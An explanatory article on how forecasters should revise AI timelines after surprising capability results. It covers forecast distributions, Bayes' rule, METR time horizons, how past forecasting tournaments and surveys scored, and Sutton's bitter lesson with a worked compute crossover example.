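# How forecasters should update AI timelines after surprising capability gains

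## What an AI timeline forecast says and what makes a result surprising

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as writing software without human programmers or doing every kind of office work better than people. Academic researchers, expert panels and small forecasting groups publish these forecasts, which differ by decades. Forecasters revise them often, lately because AI models have done things sooner than many of them expected. Working out whether a result should change a forecast, and by how much, is partly a matter of arithmetic, which requires exact inputs.

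### The distribution behind the date

People usually quote a timeline as a single year, but that year should come from a probability distribution that gives the chance the milestone will have arrived by each date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster puts that chance at 10% and 90%, respectively.

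The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, gives all three figures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made separate forecasts in August 2026 of when what they call an Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

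| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are a little over two years apart, but the 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will still not exist in April 2030, while Lifland puts the chance at nearly 50%. But Kokotajlo and Halstead have the same 10th percentile, so anyone preparing for a very early arrival has equal reason to hurry under either forecast.

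The spread of a forecast also affects how far its median moves when evidence comes in. Suppose a disappointing result leads both Kokotajlo and Lifland to take five percentage points of probability from the dates before their medians and put them in the far future. Each median then moves later until it has passed another five points. Kokotajlo has 40 points in the 29 months between his median and his 90th percentile, so if they were spread evenly, his median would move by less than four months. Lifland has 40 points across almost 41 years, so his would move by about five years. Both figures are too high, because probability is most concentrated near the median, but the contrast is real. A reader who hears only that someone's median has moved five years therefore can't tell whether that person has changed their mind a lot or a little. A median can also stay the same when someone's view has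 changed, because evidence that AI will either get there very soon or stall for a long time can add probability to both ends of the distribution without moving the middle.

Timelines nearly always have this lopsided shape, since a milestone can't arrive in the past but might take fifty years or never come. As a result, the most likely year usually falls before the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. They later added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The lopsided shape also means that another year of data could widen a forecast. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project pointed out that if arrival came to look more distant, the group might grow less confident. The uncertainty would then spread over more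 years, and growth in research staff and in compute (the computation used to train or run AI models) slows further into the future.

### The milestone behind the date

People use "timelines" to mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it has some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, among other things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of how forecasters reacted to that autumn's news, uses "Time Until What?" as a heading.

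The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should roughly coincide, but they are 69 years apart. The gap was only ten years for the 10% forecasts, which were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

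The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a stricter definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than most. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on commercial sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

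Both dates are conditional, which people tend to leave out when they quote them. The panelists first gave a probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median answer was 80%), and then gave a date assuming this happens. For experts, the conditional dates are 2039 at 25%, 2050 at 50% and 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two points puts the 50% date around 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is too early by roughly seven years. This estimate is rough because the panelist with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.

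*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is from the other end of the field. In November 2026, it forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel at one line of work, inside one company, with no limit on cost, while LEAP's AGI has to excel at every desk job and be affordable. The forecasts were also made at different times, and the AI Futures Project was responding to evidence that the LEAP panelists didn't have in the spring. But the forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance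 that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. That AI would have to be more capable than LEAP's AGI, yet the median LEAP expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, traces much of the disagreement to the step between the two milestones. Many people with long timelines think AI could automate AI research and still lack what it needs for other work, chiefly data from fields outside AI research. Mowshowitz instead expects that a superhuman researcher would quickly build the more general system. He puts the chance of the researcher itself at under 50% for 2027, though "not so far under". Evidence that AI research is speeding up bears directly on the first milestone but does not settle how long the second will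 take to follow.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many of the results that lead forecasters to change their timelines come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. A percentage score is hard to relate to anything outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR, the nonprofit where the researchers work, evaluates AI models, and its chart of time horizons has become a standard input to forecasts.

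To produce a figure, METR's staff pay skilled professionals to do each task and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks they have to rely on estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, and the staff fit a curve to the successes and failures. In its usual form the curve is

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

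where t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the right-hand side is zero, which means even odds. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Wijk and colleagues put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes on the 50% measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

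The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. The model usually finishes far sooner, and it may not be able to do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with a clear right answer, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

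Estimates of a single model's time horizon are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, so a model may land at double the trend because of noise. The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,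 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the climb from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Benchmark tasks also differ from real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-style time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-style horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam derived them from a different capability index, so the ratios are uncertain, but only a very large conversion error could close the gap. METR has been moving its tests toward messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable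 Tasks* (2026) highlighted one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The standard rule for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

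Say a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that a pipe is leaking behind the kitchen wall. She turns off every tap at night and in the morning finds that the water meter has moved. That would happen 90% of the time if there were a leak and 15% of the time if there weren't, because toilets run and people forget about the ice maker. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90 / 0.15, or 6. Multiplying her initial odds of 1:4 by 6 gives 6:4, which is a 60% chance of a leak.

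Suppose instead that she reads the meter after a day of laundry and showers, and it has moved by hundreds of litres. This change is much larger, but it gives her no useful evidence because the meter would have moved about as much either way. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so her estimate stays at 20%.

### Surprising and merely impressive

For the purpose of revising a timeline, a result is surprising if the forecaster had recorded a low probability for it before it happened, regardless of how striking it looks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. This was longer than GPT-5's, but METR called it "an on-trend improvement", so forecasters who had already been extrapolating the trend had no reason to change their dates.

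The AI Futures Project's November forecast followed a clearly surprising result. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had published model-based forecasts, and even the most aggressive gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by that month. Any exact figure is improbable in advance, so surprise should be judged by the probability the forecaster gave to a result at least that extreme. It also depends on how accurate the measurement is, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

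Nobody can calculate how surprising a result was without a recorded forecast distribution. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the year-end figure looks likely to be well above both medians. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a result above the median half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the medians, so readers can't tell whether the panelists gave a much higher figure a one-in-three chance or a one-in-fifty chance.

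An expected result can still be informative if the forecaster had taken some other outcome seriously. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on AI being in a fast phase and 70% on steady progress, and thinks an on-trend year has a 20% chance in the fast phase and an 80% chance otherwise. The overall chance of an on-trend year is 62%, so it would not be a surprise. But an on-trend year is only a quarter as likely in the fast phase as under steady progress, so seeing one lowers the probability of the fast phase from 30% to about 10%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, lowered the odds of AI research being fully automated before 2028 because unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible and didn't happen. An impressive result leaves a forecast unchanged only when it was about equally likely under every scenario the forecaster took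 seriously.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their dates after METR's November estimate should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, some of the surprise came from outdated forecasts rather than from the estimate itself.

That possibility affects the order in which a forecaster should work. The forecaster first measures the surprise against the recorded forecast and the measurement error, because many striking results turn out not to be surprising by that standard. Next, the forecaster decides what the result is evidence for, since faster progress on software with automatic tests may mean little for the jobs in LEAP's definition. Only after these steps can the forecaster convert the result into a new date. If the forecaster's model had given the outcome a probability of a few percent or less, the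 forecaster should test the model before trusting the date it produces. A forecaster whose last several surprises all pointed the same way should also ask whether the next forecast will be wrong in that direction.

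## How past forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Since 2022, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, each with a deadline and a rule for settling the question. Many of those deadlines have passed. Forecasters often underestimated progress and sometimes overestimated it, and the direction of the error depended a good deal on what they were forecasting.

### The 2022 tournament

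Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions. Of the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, four were about what AI models could do. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group put on what happened.

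| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected these results, but the experts gave them higher probabilities. For each result, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities is a likelihood ratio, which measures how far the result should shift someone's trust from one group's view of AI to the other's. Multiplying the four ratios together favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this wrongly treats the questions as independent, when a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores at once. If the four results amount to one piece of evidence, they favour the experts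 by a factor of between 2 and 4, the range of the individual ratios.

The superforecasters' weakness on AI hardly affected their overall record. Across all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. The superforecasters were also not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by a factor of at least thirty.

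Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply, so its success came from the other questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, and there is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, though they did not beat the trend rule.

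A simple trend line has since done well at predicting when AI models would match superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the two using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). In late 2025 the best models trailed by 0.017 points, after improving by 0.015 in the previous year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended that trend and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By the summer of 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This was a few months before the projected date and well within the interval.

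### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the online publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It got 421 responses, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers.

The respondents were an unusual group. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

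| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

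On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches a human expert. Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the figures several weeks later.

These are good forecasts for a year in which some of the scores more than doubled. The clear miss is Cybench, a hacking test. Some of the forecasters who explained their answers had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it for fear of scrutiny. The OSWorld comparison is loose because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, so the best model available might have done better.

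Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so most of them had a fair idea of how uncertain they were.

Forecasters did worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges included the result. Part of the error came from the starting figure. The organisers had given respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the figure provided. Applying that multiple to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which closes some 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because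 revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which almost nobody predicted.

Respondents had mixed results forecasting the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and that happened too. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving meaningful help to people with basic training.

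### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began in the summer of 2025 and forecasts further ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its early results. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, and forecast alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which show how surprised they should be by the outcome.

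On FrontierMath the panelists were told that the best score was 19%.

| End of year | Median expert | Median expert's 75th percentile | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 50% |

The score was about 41% at the end of 2025, just inside the upper end of the median expert's 50% forecast range. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September 2026, passing the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030 more than four years early. Todd, who was also on the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030, so even a much more bullish forecaster expected this progress years too late.

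Coding forecasts failed sooner. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

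The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on a test with only 15 problems, as a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models before it had solved one each, and three between them. With five correct answers out of 15, a model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was certainly too low, but the test is too small to show how far AI had moved.

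In spring 2026, experts forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The panelists had started from a figure of 1.5 hours. METR's original doubling time of about seven months would lead to the experts' figure, so the experts seem to have expected the old trend to continue for the rest of 2026. Before the survey closed, one model had already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and almost matched the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters.

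The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes one and a quarter doublings, which at seven months each would be complete in the autumn of 2027. A 2030 date implies a sharp slowdown after 3.4 hours, with each doubling taking roughly three years. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. These are medians of separate questions, so it's possible that no one held both views, but the experts as a group were much more conservative about dates than about the next year's level. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track.

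The panel's forecast of AI use at work was too low because it started from an outdated figure. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The panelists had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early draft of an economics paper whose later version implied about 4.1%. If the 5.7% was calculated the same way as the 4.1%, use grew by around 40%, less than the doubling the panelists expected.

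Revenue forecasts were too low even when they started from recent figures. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd, however, thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

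Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge of these forecasts. But he also scores his own forecasts and explains why he underestimated progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

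### Why two crowds differed on FrontierMath

AI Digest's readers forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. LEAP's experts forecast 31% for the same date, even though they answered about six months later, when they should have known more. This difference doesn't really show that AI Digest's readers understood AI better than LEAP's experts did.

Most of the difference between the 40% and 31% forecasts comes from the starting scores. Many of AI Digest's respondents saw 24%, OpenAI's own figure for o3, while LEAP's panelists saw 19%, Epoch AI's figure for a different model, o4-mini. On the log-odds scale, going from 24% to 40% is a move of 0.75 and going from 19% to 31% is a move of 0.65, so the experts expected nearly as much progress in about half the time. If they had started at 24% and expected the same move, they would have forecast 38%.

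The 24% was also too high. Epoch AI's own tests determined the final result, and o3's best score on them was only about 19%. So AI Digest's readers did well partly because they started from an inflated figure.

The forecasters were also lucky in their timing, because their accurate overall median combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that people who answered before o3's announcement had a median around 30% below the final result, while those who answered afterwards were around 10% too high. A smaller crowd that formed its view after the announcement forecast far too high. On *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in early 2025, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was well above the result. The last estimate on Metaculus was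 42.4%. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, and attributes the error to overreacting to o3.

The forecasts depended partly on who was in each crowd. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher FrontierMath forecasts than those who didn't. But across the research benchmarks, the respondents with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance.

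AI Digest also asked about only one year. If LEAP had done the same, its experts would have missed by a modest ten points. Their serious error was in their forecasts for 2027 and 2030, and we don't know what AI Digest's 2025 respondents would have forecast for those years.

### Forecasts that were too fast

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a benchmark on which scores rose more slowly than enthusiasts expected. AI Digest's readers forecast 88%, and the result was about 81%. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. Forecasters had sensible reasons to be optimistic, since the tasks suited the new reasoning models, companies were competing to score well on them, and benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising.

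But scores had little room left to rise. Going from 71.7% to 88% in a year would have meant solving well over half of the problems that models still failed, and they solved about a third. Some of those problems may have been impossible to solve, because between 5% and 10% of all the problems are probably flawed. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

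In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 from its scenario *AI 2027*. It gave each one a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. A different way of averaging gave 0.75 or 0.84, but the group thought this gave too much weight to compute, the subject of nearly half of the individual predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months late.

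The grade for time horizons shows how much a result can depend on the forecast used for comparison. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error.

One of the lowest grades was for the forecast of how much AI was speeding up AI research. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In early 2025 it had believed that AI was already helping researchers a fair amount, but it decided this was too high after METR published an experiment.

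In a 2025 experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down, although both the programmers and outside experts had predicted that it would speed them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists who read a description of the study predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

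People misjudged how useful existing AI tools were to experts working on large, familiar projects with high standards. Because the forecast was about tools that already existed, the error had nothing to do with how fast AI would improve. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time.

When METR (2026) tried again with newer tools from August 2025, programmers this time appeared to work faster with AI. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from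 $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but can't say by how much.

As experiments have become harder to run, METR has also returned to surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produce with AI, which can differ from how much faster they work if AI changes what they choose to work on. Forecasters shouldn't treat these answers as measurements, because participants in the first trial believed they had saved a fifth of their time when they had lost nearly that much.

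Even so, the speed-up prediction in *AI 2027* has proved more accurate than its grade suggests. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up. The prediction had looked far too aggressive in February, but by November it was nearly right, though the two measures may not match exactly.

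Self-driving cars are the usual warning against optimism about AI. Murphy and colleagues estimated that cars needing no human driver provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. One of LEAP's panelists counted more than 15 years of research and over $100 billion of investment. Another wrote that driverless cars had always looked much nearer than they turned out to be. The panelists' remarks are recollections, so they carry less weight than scored forecasts would. Current forecasts can be scored when their dates arrive. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7% of trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 2% and 8%. One panelist extrapolated the fleet growth of Waymo, the leading American operator, and got 1.4% by the start of 2028. If that extrapolation is right, the experts' 2027 forecast for this physical technology will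 have been five times too high, whereas their forecasts for mathematics were far too low.

The heads of AI companies have also predicted progress too early, but by less than their critics assumed. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. Murphy and colleagues found that company heads predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. If the same factor applied to a four-year forecast, the predicted event would take four to 12 years, so a modest error over six months could become a large one over a longer timeline. However, nobody has shown that the factor stays the same over longer periods.

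AI Digest's respondents also overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%. The actual share was around 0.6%. A few had forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and safety worries to alarm people much sooner.

### Which errors went in which direction

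Forecasters most consistently underestimated progress on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, especially when forecasting more than a year ahead. Superforecasters made the largest errors in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP, experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and the public underestimated it the most. Forecasts about famous open problems in mathematics were off by even more. Nearly everyone underestimated AI revenue, including people who expected AI to transform the world within five years.

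The forecasts that were too fast came mostly from people who were enthusiastic about AI or already using it. They overestimated progress on a benchmark near its ceiling and how alarmed the public would be. In METR's first trial, both they and economists overestimated how much time AI would save. Several of these forecasts depended on how people would use AI or respond to it, which can't be determined from a rising benchmark score. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive at the pace people with short timelines expect, and useful at the pace people with long timelines expect. The survey results mostly fit that description, but the revenue figures don't, because customers were paying far more for AI than either group had predicted.

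Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who expected the same, finds that there hasn't been one. The forecasters deserve some credit for not assuming that better benchmark scores would quickly show up in national statistics. They deserve less than they would for correctly forecasting a big change, since "no change" is usually a safe prediction for a large economy over a year or two.

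How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. At the end of 2025, AI Digest's readers had been about right on benchmarks, LEAP's experts had been only modestly low on FrontierMath, and *AI 2027* had predicted much faster progress than had occurred. By the autumn of 2026, AI had beaten the experts' 2030 forecast, and Todd was citing a new estimate from the AI Futures Project that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Someone who checked their forecasts only at the end of 2025 would have found little reason to expect the faster progress that followed.

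## Why simple methods have often beaten the complex ones researchers expected to need

Researchers have several times expected to need a detailed theory of a problem, only for a simpler method to solve it with far more compute. A forecaster has to judge how often this will happen again, because anyone who thinks a milestone needs an idea that nobody has had yet will probably give it a late date.

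### The bitter lesson

The best-known account of this pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who developed much of reinforcement learning, the training of programs by trial, error and reward. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He singled out search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning, in which it improves from data or its own experience.

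In chess, most researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Researchers have since replaced them with neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values.

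Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers work as if they will always have the computers they have now. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But massively more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and general methods can use it.

Researchers keep making this mistake, he argues, because building in knowledge is satisfying and always helps at first. But it takes time away from work on general methods, and the added knowledge makes their programs more complicated and harder to scale up. After Kasparov's defeat, chess researchers who had worked this way objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess like that. Neither objection would have helped anyone predict the result of the match, though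 both may be fair.

### A worked crossover

Suppose two methods take the same test, scored from 0 to 100. A hand-designed method starts at 60 and gains 1 point each time compute doubles. A general method starts at 30 and gains 4 points per doubling. The gap of 30 points shrinks by 3 with every doubling, so

doublings until crossover = starting gap / difference in gain per doubling = 30 / (4 − 1) = 10

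The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, a general method that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a specialized one to match its performance would catch up in about five years.

| Year | Doublings | Hand-designed method | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 62 | 38 |
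| 3 | 6 | 66 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 78 |

If a general method trails its rival by 30 points and new ideas narrow the gap by 2 points a year, a forecaster who holds compute constant will expect it to catch up in 15 years. But if growing compute narrows the gap by another 6 points a year, the method will catch up in less than four years. The forecast would be off by more than a decade despite being right about the pace of new ideas.

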